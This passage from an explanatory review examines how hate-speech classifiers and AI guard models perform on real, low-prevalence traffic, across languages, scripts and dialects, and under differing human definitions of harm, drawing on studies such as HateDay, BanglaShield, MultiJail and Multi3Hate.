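With the best model for each language, average precision on HateDay was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. In the country samples, it was 42.9% for India, 30.9% for Nigeria, 12.3% for the United States and 9.1% for Kenya. These figures are rough, since the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. Precision for English was 10.1%, which is low for a European language, although English has more labelled data than any other language in the study.

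Posts that were offensive but not hateful caused many of the errors. They were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful posts and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Classifiers give them high scores because they contain the same swear words as hate speech. This case-mix problem gets worse where offensive posts are common and hateful ones are rare. Classifiers also gave high scores to posts that quoted hate speech to criticise it, and to replies that couldn't be judged without the rest of the conversation.

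Another problem was that academic datasets focus less on political groups, which were the target of up to 66% of the hate in the German sample. In 10 of the 12 samples, political hate was over-represented among the hateful tweets that the best model failed to rank in the top 1%. Tonneau and colleagues found that average precision was higher where the targets covered by datasets more closely matched the targets people actually attack (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data was not clearly related to performance.

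This correlation is based on only 12 samples, and prevalence may explain part of it. India had a good match and the highest average precision, but it also had the highest share of hate, which raises average precision regardless of the match. The correlation does help explain the poor English result, since the English sample contained a lot of political hate and the datasets contained little.

### How much of the fall comes from rarity

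Average precision depends on prevalence, and hateful posts are much more common in academic datasets, so the drop from 40% to 9.4% doesn't mean the classifiers lost three quarters of their ability. Any model that does no worse than chance has an average precision at least as high as the prevalence, so the lowest score in each language gives a rough upper limit on how common hate is in that language's academic data. This limit is about 10% for Arabic, 16% for Portuguese and 62% for Indonesian.

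A simple model shows how much rarity could matter. Suppose the scores of hateful posts and of all other posts follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an average precision of 40% on academic data. If 10% of the academic posts are hateful, average precision with the same curves falls to about 6% on data where 0.7% of posts are hateful. If 30% of the academic posts are hateful, it falls to about 1%, because 40% is then not much better than chance.

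The actual figure of 9.4% is higher than either estimate. The lower share of hateful posts could therefore explain the whole average fall, and the classifiers may even have separated hateful posts from the rest better on HateDay than on the academic data. The Nigerian results are similar. An average precision of 83% on data where 30% of tweets are hateful would become about 7% at a prevalence of 0.16%, yet the best model scored 34%. This is probably because a random sample is full of greetings and football talk that no classifier would mistake for hate. These estimates are approximate because real scores don't follow exact bell curves.

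Rarity can't explain everything, however, because it affects all models tested on the same data. On the Spanish academic data, the open-source model RoBERTuito scored 72.6% and Perspective scored 50.9%. On HateDay, RoBERTuito scored 8.2% and Perspective scored 34.1%. At any given recall, the model with the lower false-positive rate has the higher precision whatever the prevalence, so a change in prevalence alone could not have reversed the order if RoBERTuito had been ahead at every level of recall. The reversal suggests that RoBERTuito's ranking of posts got worse relative to Perspective's. One plausible reason is that the academic data combined all the public Spanish datasets its builders could find, probably including some used to train RoBERTuito.

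Those datasets came from an earlier survey of 75 by Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), *From Languages to Geographies*, which notes that such collections over-represent hateful posts and certain topics and users. A model trained on one of them could learn patterns that help on the others but are useless elsewhere. The Nigerian study gives a similar example. A model trained on American posts had an average precision of 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets, while the best model trained on Nigerian posts had 34%. Both were tested on the same tweets, so prevalence was identical.

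The best remedy for low precision depends on its cause. If precision is low because harmful cases are rare, more training data may help only a little, and the deployer needs a much lower false-positive rate or people to check the flags. If it is low because the classifier has learned the wrong words or targets, better local data could help a lot, but correcting the scores for the new prevalence would not.

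### Newer models on representative data

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues again studied tweets from the same day. They used larger random samples of 30,000 tweets each and Twitter's narrower definition of hate, which left out political groups. Under this definition, an average of 0.29% of tweets in the eight languages were hateful. The table compares the best-scoring model in each sample with the earlier results.

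| Sample | Best average precision, HateDay | Share hateful, 2026 study | Best average precision, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% | 0.60% | 31% |
| Turkish | 6.5% | 0.50% | 2% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 0.32% | 28% |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 0.25% | 8% |
| German | 19.3% | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 10.1% | 0.19% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 0.12% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | 0.11% | 21% |
| India | 42.9% | 0.56% | 28% |
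| Kenya | 9.1% | 0.20% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 30.9% | 0.17% | 5% |
| United States | 12.3% | 0.17% | 7% |

The rarity of hate does not explain the differences in precision between languages. Hate was more than four times as common in Turkish as in Portuguese, but average precision was 2% in Turkish and 21% in Portuguese. Perspective, the best model for both, does not officially support Turkish. The fall in Nigeria from 30.9% to 5% is harder to explain, since political hate was already uncommon there. The later Nigerian sample had only 51 hateful tweets, so neither figure is very reliable.

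The 2026 study also tested GPT-5.1, a leading OpenAI language model released in late 2025. It caught a large share of the hate but flagged so many harmless tweets that its precision was very low. Differing definitions may partly explain this. GPT-5.1 was prompted to count subtle or implicit negativity towards a group, while the human labellers followed a policy about direct attacks and incitement to violence. The researchers also gave it no examples from the local data and no further training. Still, the result suggests that using a much more capable model does not automatically solve the problem of rare harm. Stronger models have come out since, and the benchmarks in *Exstill* can't show how newer guard models would perform on ordinary traffic.

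A classifier with low precision can still help reviewers find harmful posts. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Out of 100,000 tweets, reviewers who checked the top 3,200 would find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones. About one in 22 of the tweets they read would be hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using classifiers to choose posts for human review rather than to remove posts automatically.

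The number of posts that reviewers must read rises quickly with the share of hate that a platform wants to catch. As a share of all posts, it equals recall times prevalence divided by precision. On HateDay, catching more than 80% of hate would have meant reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone. Reviewing 1% of tweets would have caught only 20% to 40% of hate in most samples.

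A deployer can forecast precision without a test set that matches the prevalence in its traffic. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends collecting enough cases to estimate sensitivity and the false-positive rate well, then calculating precision for each plausible prevalence. The harmless cases should come from the deployer's own traffic. If a deployer labels 10,000 random messages at a prevalence of 0.7%, it can estimate a 5% false-positive rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. But only about 70 of those messages will be harmful, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% could be off by 7 points in either direction.

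## How language, dialect and script affect detection

A classifier's false positive and false negative rates can both change when the language changes. Guard models learn mostly from examples in English and a few other widely used languages, as Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues note in *BanglaShield* (2026). For other languages, vendors rely on the model to generalize from these examples, which is much harder for some kinds of text than for others.

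### How a classifier applies English examples to another language

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Names, numbers and borrowed words often produce the same tokens in two languages, so what the classifier learned about them in English applies directly to the other language. This helps most between languages with the same alphabet and many words in common. Shared tokens can also mislead the classifier, because the same letters may spell different words, such as *Gift*, which means "poison" in German.

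The model then turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts it, layer by layer, to reflect the surrounding words. If the training text covered many languages, sentences that mean the same thing tend to get similar numbers. A classifier that learned to recognise English threats from those numbers can also recognise Spanish ones, even without labelled Spanish examples. But the model must have been trained on enough Spanish text to give a Spanish sentence numbers similar to those of its English equivalent. It may do this badly for a low-resource language, which has little digital text or labelled data for training.

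Developers can also machine-translate their labelled English examples and train on the translations. Sabadin and colleagues note that the makers of Qwen3Guard, which covers 119 languages, and PolyGuard, an open guard model that covers 17, both relied heavily on machine translation. Each example keeps its English label, even if the label no longer fits the translation. Translation software tends to produce standard grammar in the standard script, and the examples still cover the topics the English writers chose.

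Informal writing causes trouble for all three methods. About 250 million people speak Bangla, and online they write it in its own script, in Latin letters (romanised Bangla) or mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. To test how well a classifier transfers between these forms, Kabir and colleagues made a romanised and a mixed version of each of 10,245 Bangla prompts. They trained a small classifier to sort prompts into four levels, from safe to severe. The table gives its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the four levels, out of 100.

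| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on romanised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The romanised prompts contained the same words in the same order as the originals, but writing them in Latin script halved the score. The loss of shared tokens is a likely reason. The mixed prompts kept about 60% of the original words unchanged, whereas the romanised prompts contained no Bangla characters. The underlying model had trained on pairs of native-script and romanised text from Indian languages, but shared representations did not make up the difference. Adding romanised examples to the training data solved most of the problem.

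Software did all the romanising, and nobody checked it by hand. People spell romanised Bangla in many different ways, so their messages are probably harder for a classifier than the machine-romanised text. The mixed prompts are also artificial, because the software swapped individual words for translations without following the grammar that bilingual speakers use. The good results on mixed text may therefore not hold for real conversations.

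Existing guard models also performed poorly on romanised text. PolyGuard missed 33% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60% of the same prompts in Latin letters. IndicGuard, a guard model for Indian languages, missed 30% and 63%. Llama Guard 3 missed more than half in both scripts. Romanisation affected some general-purpose models less. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which Kabir and colleagues asked to classify the prompts, missed 47% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 49% in romanised form, but Cohere's Command A+ went from 49% to 88%.

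The differences between scripts are more reliable than the miss rates. Kabir and colleagues converted their labels from the categories of older datasets, and their unsafe prompts include insults that ask for nothing harmful. A guard model designed to catch dangerous requests might reasonably let some of these through. But the prompts and labels were the same in every script, so doubtful labels cannot explain why PolyGuard's miss rate nearly doubled.

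IndicGuard's own evaluation did not show this weakness. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for user prompts of 0.84 to 0.85 in all ten Indian languages, using a separately trained model for each, and 0.86 in English. A deployer could easily conclude from these figures that the language problem was solved. The results for the new classifier in *BanglaShield* call for similar caution. It missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any form, but this was an internal test, and 576 of the 698 safe test prompts were product complaints fitted into templates, which a trained model can easily recognise.

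### Dialect and reclaimed words

African American English shares its alphabet and most of its words with other American English, so a classifier trained on English can process most of it. The problem that researchers identified in 2019 came largely from the labels in the training data. According to a summary by Sabadin and colleagues, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that text with markers of African American English was more likely to be labelled toxic in widely used hate-speech datasets. Classifiers trained on this data learned the same association and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect "offensive" as other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

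A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, so if annotators often mark harmless tweets in a dialect as offensive, it learns to treat the dialect's grammar as a sign of offence. More data labelled the same way strengthens that link. Thomas Davidson, Debasmita Bhattacharya and Ingmar Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found this bias in all five, so it did not come from a single group of annotators. They warned that such classifiers would do the most harm to the people most often targeted by abuse.

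Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way, cause a related error. HateCheck (2021) ran functional tests on four models, two of them commercial services. The models recognized only about 18% to 40% of the harmless messages with reclaimed slurs as harmless, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. HateCheck suggests that the models had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but few friendly slurs. Another 2021 study found that a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because mock insults between friends contain the same words as real ones.

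Later work suggests that newer language models still treat African American English differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training, and found that they agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the dialect than on mainstream white American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models tended to switch to standard English when continuing text written in the dialect. Grammar had the strongest effect, particularly the double negative in phrases such as "ain't nobody".

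Biased filters can also leave later models with less African American English to learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of the dialect from training data, where it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

None of these recent studies measures how often a current guard model wrongly flags African American English, so it is unclear whether the factor of two from 2019 still applies or whether the problem has gone away. The closest evidence is a test by Sabadin and colleagues, in which a small version of Qwen3Guard released in 2025 flagged 52% of harmless English messages that contained reclaimed slurs.

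### Five systems in eleven languages

Some harmful messages contain no suspicious words in any language or dialect. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a child not to tell her mother about a chat, which is alarming from an adult stranger but harmless from an older brother planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same message for grooming, coercion or scams, so their October 2026 test uses hate speech.

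The harmful cases are 138 to 145 hateful statements per language that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless cases only look like hate speech, such as a message that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. All come from HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose cases native speakers wrote or checked. The researchers tested five open systems on them: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, Qwen3Guard in two sizes (0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard. Each range in the table shows the lowest and highest results across the eleven languages.

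| System | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0–53% | 54–100% | 0.43–0.53 |
| Toxicity classifier | 39–62% | 19–54% | 0.52–0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 23–50% | 15–72% | 0.54–0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 20–31% | 9–77% | 0.54–0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 57–69% | 1–40% | 0.54–0.87 |

Individual native speakers scored between 0.70 and 0.99 on the same cases. Their score is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of harmless cases let through, because yes-or-no answers don't rank the cases, as AUROC requires. The word list doesn't rank them either, so its last column also gives balanced accuracy. The comparison with people favors the other systems, because AUROC rewards a good ranking even when the threshold is in the wrong place. For example, the toxicity classifier's typical score for harmless text was far higher in Portuguese than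 in French, so a threshold that suits one language may not suit the other.

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the annotators called 55% of the harmless cases hateful, so the models were held to a low standard. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. The next table gives the results for the two larger guard models.

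| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: AUROC | PolyGuard: flagged | PolyGuard: missed | PolyGuard: AUROC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 0.80 | 61.2% | 5.7% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Italian | 26.1% | 11.4% | 0.83 | 59.1% | 1.4% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
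| Dutch | 25.1% | 10.0% | 0.84 | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | 25.6% | 12.3% | 0.82 | 63.6% | 3.6% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 0.80 | 63.0% | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 0.77 | 63.9% | 2.9% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

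In nine languages, the two larger guard models had an average AUROC of 0.81, against 0.65 for the smaller Qwen3Guard 0.6B. In Arabic they reached only 0.59, against 0.55 for the small model, and in romanised Hindi all three scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served languages was therefore wider for the larger models, at about 0.3, than for the small one, at about 0.2.

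Arabic and Hindi are both among the 17 languages that PolyGuard officially covers. Its Hindi training data may have been mostly in the native Devanagari script, which would fit the Bangla results, but script cannot explain the failure in Arabic. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi, so the test cases were not too unclear to judge. Software can also handle romanised Hindi at least to some extent, since the toxicity classifier had an AUROC of 0.64 in it, its best result in any language.

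The Hindi results also show how misleading one error rate can be. All three guard models missed more hate in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also flagged the fewest harmless cases there. The word list flagged no harmless cases in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and could not match a single romanised word. Counting only wrongful flags would therefore suggest that Hindi speakers were treated best. PolyGuard did poorly on both measures in Arabic, where it flagged more harmless cases than in any other language and had a higher miss rate than in any other language except Hindi.

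Sabadin and colleagues have a commercial interest in arguing that classifiers should look at behaviour instead of words. Gabriel Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which sells this kind of detection, Nicola Harding is its chief scientific officer, and Sarah Kingston advises it. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the output for each case, so others can check the figures.

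More importantly, the researchers tested the guard models outside their intended task. These models judge what people ask of an AI assistant, and a hateful remark is often not a request at all. The harmless cases were also deliberately confusing, so PolyGuard's 61% false-positive rate in English is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary traffic. But the mismatch was the same in every language, so it does not obviously explain why results were so much worse in Arabic and Hindi. Differences in the test cases might explain some of the gap. The cases follow the same categories in each language but are not translations of one another, and the implicit hate in each language comes from only about 20 templates.

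### Separating the language from the prompt

A fairer comparison would account for how hard each prompt is. Zhang, Patel and colleagues attempted this for AI assistants in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). They measured whether an assistant itself responded safely to a harmful prompt, and did not test separate classifiers. An assistant may handle a language differently from the guard model placed in front of it, so the results are only indirect evidence about guard models.

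Zhang and colleagues used 315 prompts in ten languages from a public dataset called MultiJail. They collected ten responses to each from 61 configurations, which were 16 commercial models with up to four settings for the randomness of their output. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response was safe. They then fitted a formula that psychologists use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions:

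P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general robustness, and δ is how much that changes in the language in question.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, and γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

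The chance of a safe response rises with the model's robustness and falls with the difficulty of the prompt and the language. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so an invented model with θ = 1 has a σ(2), or 88%, chance of responding safely to a prompt with β = 0 and α = 2. If the model is slightly weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.25) and Swahili is slightly harder for every model (γ = 0.25), the chance falls to σ(1), or 73%. If this prompt is also unusually hard in Swahili (τ = 0.5), it falls to 50%. Which of these effects was responsible could not be determined from a simple failure rate.

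The formula alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages, held their τ values close to zero, and assumed that most of the others were small too. The estimates of τ depend partly on that choice, though other checks for prompts that behave differently across languages broadly supported it.

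English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Because many of the configurations are the same model with different settings, the 22 represent fewer distinct models. With only one configuration per model, English was the least safe for six of 16. The share was similar in a second dataset, although the group there included several GPT configurations.

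A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it fails to understand the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of Grok's responses, too few to explain the difference. Incomprehension could be a bigger problem for weaker models and languages with less data. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that assistants often failed to help with unsafe requests in African languages because their answers were garbled or incomplete. All ten assistants scored higher in English on a safety measure that also covered harmless requests.

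Poor translation explains little of the variation between prompts. It correlated only weakly with τ and accounted for about 1% of the variance. Bad translations did matter in extreme cases, such as when a prompt about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car. Native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had extreme τ values despite perfect translations. In 12 of them, they found a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that seemed less threatening in their language.

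These results are evidence against the assumption that safety always gets worse the further a language is from English. They are compatible with the eleven-language test because assistants' refusals and classifiers' rankings measure different things. Language effects differ between model families, so a deployer who has tested one model in Bengali has learned little about how another will perform.

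### Translated and natively written tests

Translated test sets are inadequate even if translation quality has only a small effect on average. Every prompt in MultiJail began in English, so even a perfect translation leaves out whatever a Bengali speaker would have written unprompted. And when a translation removes the harm but the label stays the same, a classifier that correctly identifies the text as harmless is marked wrong. Native speakers checked 945 of the MultiJail translations and found noticeable problems in about 11%.

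Vendors still rely on translated tests. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model with consistently high scores in eight languages other than English, apart from a slight drop in Japanese. The company made the test by machine-translating its English benchmarks. The seven languages besides Japanese are major European languages or regional forms of one, and none of the eight is low-resource. A company with customers in Ethiopia or Myanmar would learn almost nothing from those scores. Regional developers also use translated tests. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a guard model for Southeast Asia, notes that one of its benchmarks was translated with Google Translate without human checks.

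*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of translated and natively written prompts. It tested 20 models and four commercial moderation services in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For one part of the benchmark, native speakers corrected machine translations of existing English prompts. For another, native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts about local subjects, such as festivals and public figures, in both English and their own language.

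Systems scored about 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages than in English on both the natively written and the translated prompts, measured by average precision out of 100. The natively written prompts were easier overall. In the regional languages, systems averaged about 88 on them and about 82 on the translated ones, even though both sets had a balanced mix of safe and harmful cases. Local names and customs therefore did not confuse the systems much when the intent was obvious. The gap between English and the regional languages varied widely by system. On the natively written prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B scored only 1 point lower outside English, while the smallest PolyGuard model scored 15 points lower. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

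A third part of the benchmark covered requests for content that encourages people to break local taboos. Average precision was more than 40 points lower on these prompts than on the natively written ones, in both English and the regional languages, so language alone cannot explain the drop. Tasawong and colleagues attribute it to the classifiers' weak knowledge of local norms, which is probably part of the cause. But the taboo prompts also had a different mix of labels, with many ambiguous prompts that the researchers counted as safe, and average precision falls when a smaller share of prompts is harmful.

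In *BanglaShield*, by contrast, general-purpose models did worst on the natively written Bangla prompts, which draw on court records and news reports from Bangladesh. The models assigned the right level to only 9% of these prompts, the lowest share for any source. This may reflect the severity of the cases more than who wrote them, because 88 of the 108 test prompts belonged to the "severe" level, which the models rarely used for any prompt. Natively written tests are still the better choice because they contain what local people actually say, but the evidence so far does not show that they are always harder.

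The largest losses appear in African languages. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built *UbuntuGuard* from English questions that came from a project involving 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. Language models turned these into safety policies and conversations, and Google Translate put them into ten African languages. A guard model then judged whether the assistant in each conversation had broken the policy. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

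| Guard model | All in English | English policy, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard model that takes a written policy as input, did best in English, and their scores dropped a lot when the text was in another language. The larger version did far worse than the smaller one when both the text and the policy were in an African language. PolyGuard's scores barely changed across languages, but they were mediocre throughout.

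Translation errors probably account for some of the losses, especially in the last column. Before filtering, translated policies had an average quality score of 43 out of 100 in Igbo and 54 in Yoruba. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded translations that scored 70 or lower, a cutoff they set by having one native speaker in each of four languages check 20 examples. Some of the remaining policies may still be too confusing for a guard model to apply.

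*AfriGuard* involved more human checking. A language model wrote the prompts in English, but annotators corrected the machine translations and three native speakers labelled each prompt. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53% or less in the African languages, close to what random guessing would achieve on a roughly even mix of safe and unsafe prompts. Most commercial general-purpose models did much better, and an open model with extra training on African languages reached 90.6%.

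Azime and colleagues also found that the Llama Guard models and WildGuard, another open guard model, mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless ones. A deployer in Nigeria who replaced Llama Guard because it missed too many harmful prompts could therefore end up blocking ordinary questions in Hausa or Yoruba.

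## Disagreement over what counts as harm

Every error rate depends on how cases are labelled as harmful or not, and even experts with official definitions can disagree about those labels. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 visits to a nine-hospital group in the north-eastern United States. They had trained the model on the group's own earlier patients, so the test patients were similar to those in the training data. The model scored patients without showing the scores to clinicians, and the researchers compared the scores with three official definitions of sepsis.

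| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research, building models | 2.9% | 0.89 | 24% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 16% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 11% |

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, but its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. Its average precision was highest for Sepsis-3, largely because that definition counts the most patients as having sepsis. A random ranking would have an average precision equal to the prevalence of sepsis under each definition. The model's average precision was about 13 times that baseline for SEP-1, eight times for Sepsis-3 and six times for Adult Sepsis Event.

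The definitions also differ on when sepsis begins. Median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival under Adult Sepsis Event and 5.8 hours under SEP-1. The researchers counted only scores from before onset, so the model had less time to collect data under Adult Sepsis Event, which may partly explain its lower AUROC with that definition.

An accuracy figure means little without the definition used to calculate it. A hospital that reads "0.94" in a brochure and then measures 0.85 may have nothing wrong with its model. In the first Epic study, the definition and the hospital both changed, so the definition's share of the drop is unclear. Here, changing the definition alone moved AUROC by 0.09, more than twice what intensive care models lost on average when they moved to a new hospital.

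Studies also define hate speech differently. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups as hate speech and found that 1.0% of German tweets qualified. Their later study excluded those attacks and found 0.25%. A classifier that followed the broader definition perfectly would have had a precision of at most about 25% when scored against the narrower one.

### Concept shift

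Concept shift happens when the same message deserves a different label in a different community. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) asked people in five countries to label the same memes. One meme joked about arriving in Cologne just in time for New Year, and only the German raters judged it hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, people in Cologne filed about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a bitter argument about refugees.

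A classifier trained on American labels could reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about this meme in Germany. More American data would not help, and a held-out test would not reveal the problem, because American raters would have labelled the test too.

The German raters probably knew something the others did not. In other cases, people understand a message the same way but disagree about whether it is acceptable. Both kinds of disagreement produce concept shift, but more information can resolve only the first.

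### How raters' beliefs affect their labels

Raters within one country also disagree, partly in predictable ways. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. They also measured the raters' attitudes with questionnaires, including one on racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated posts prejudiced against Black people as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation between raters. Conservatives also gave these posts lower racism ratings (−0.44), while people who thought hate speech does serious harm gave them higher ones (0.53). The rater's race mattered less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 and white raters 3.59.

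The results for African American English were much weaker. Raters' racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with how racist they found harmless posts in the dialect, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white raters did not clearly differ in how offensive they found these posts. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist, but many of those posts also contained swearing or slurs. Raters' beliefs therefore explain missed abuse of Black people better than they explain wrongful flags on African American English.

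Sap and colleagues also compared the second study's ratings with scores from Perspective. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This suggests that a classifier can reflect some raters' views more than others'. However, both correlations are weak, the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call the analysis a pilot.

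A rater may also be guessing how someone else would react. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people who label AI-generated images for safety, found that most raters thought the images would harm others more than themselves. But the raters seemed to have different people in mind from one another, and the instructions did not specify whom to consider. When such a rater marks an image as harmful, the label doesn't show who they thought it would harm.

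### The same posts in several countries

Bui and colleagues collected 300 memes with English captions, translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had native speakers correct the translations. In each of five countries (the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China), at least five people labelled every meme, and the majority decided the country's label. All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes. Pairs of countries agreed on 74% on average, but the United States and India agreed on only 67%.

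American raters called 51% of the memes hateful and Indian raters 60%. The two countries' labels agreed on 67% of the memes, so both groups called about 39% hateful, while about 12% were hateful only to the Americans and about 21% only to the Indians.

| | Hateful in India | Not hateful in India | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful in the US | 117 | 36 | 153 |
| Not hateful in the US | 63 | 84 | 147 |
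| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

A classifier that matched every American label would make no errors by American standards, but by Indian standards it would miss 63 of the 180 hateful memes (35%) and wrongly flag 36 of the 120 harmless ones (30%).

Culture accounts for only part of the disagreement between countries. Two groups of only five people may disagree even if they come from the same place. When Bui and colleagues drew pairs of groups at random from all five countries, the groups agreed on 79% of memes on average. So about 21 points of the 33-point disagreement between the United States and India could have arisen between any two small groups, which leaves about 12 points for nationality. The average pair of countries has only about 5 points left.

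The pattern is similar when everyone reads the same language. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) gave 1,580 English posts to five raters per post in each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The labels from all five countries matched on 56% of the posts. Labels from pairs of countries matched on 79% on average, compared with 81% for random groups of raters. The rate was 84% for Australia and Britain and 74% for Singapore and South Africa. Sarcasm was the most common reason for disagreement, followed by personal views on divisive subjects.

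*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered the most countries. In it, 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, rated English comments for offensiveness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement within each region was between 0.09 and 0.14. Agreement between people in different regions was only slightly lower, at 0.10 or 0.11 on average. The low level is unsurprising because the researchers deliberately chose many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about. The small difference is more informative, because it means that knowing a rater's region barely helps predict how that person will label a particular comment.

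Raters' nationality affects their judgments more on some subjects than on others. In Bui and colleagues' study, pairs of countries agreed about memes on transgender people 61% of the time on average, but the United States and China agreed only 42% of the time. These figures are rough because the memes used only three images. Davani and colleagues also found that regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation than about other comments. For example, regions disagreed about a comment on transgender athletes, but not along Western and non-Western lines. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indian and Chinese regions did not.

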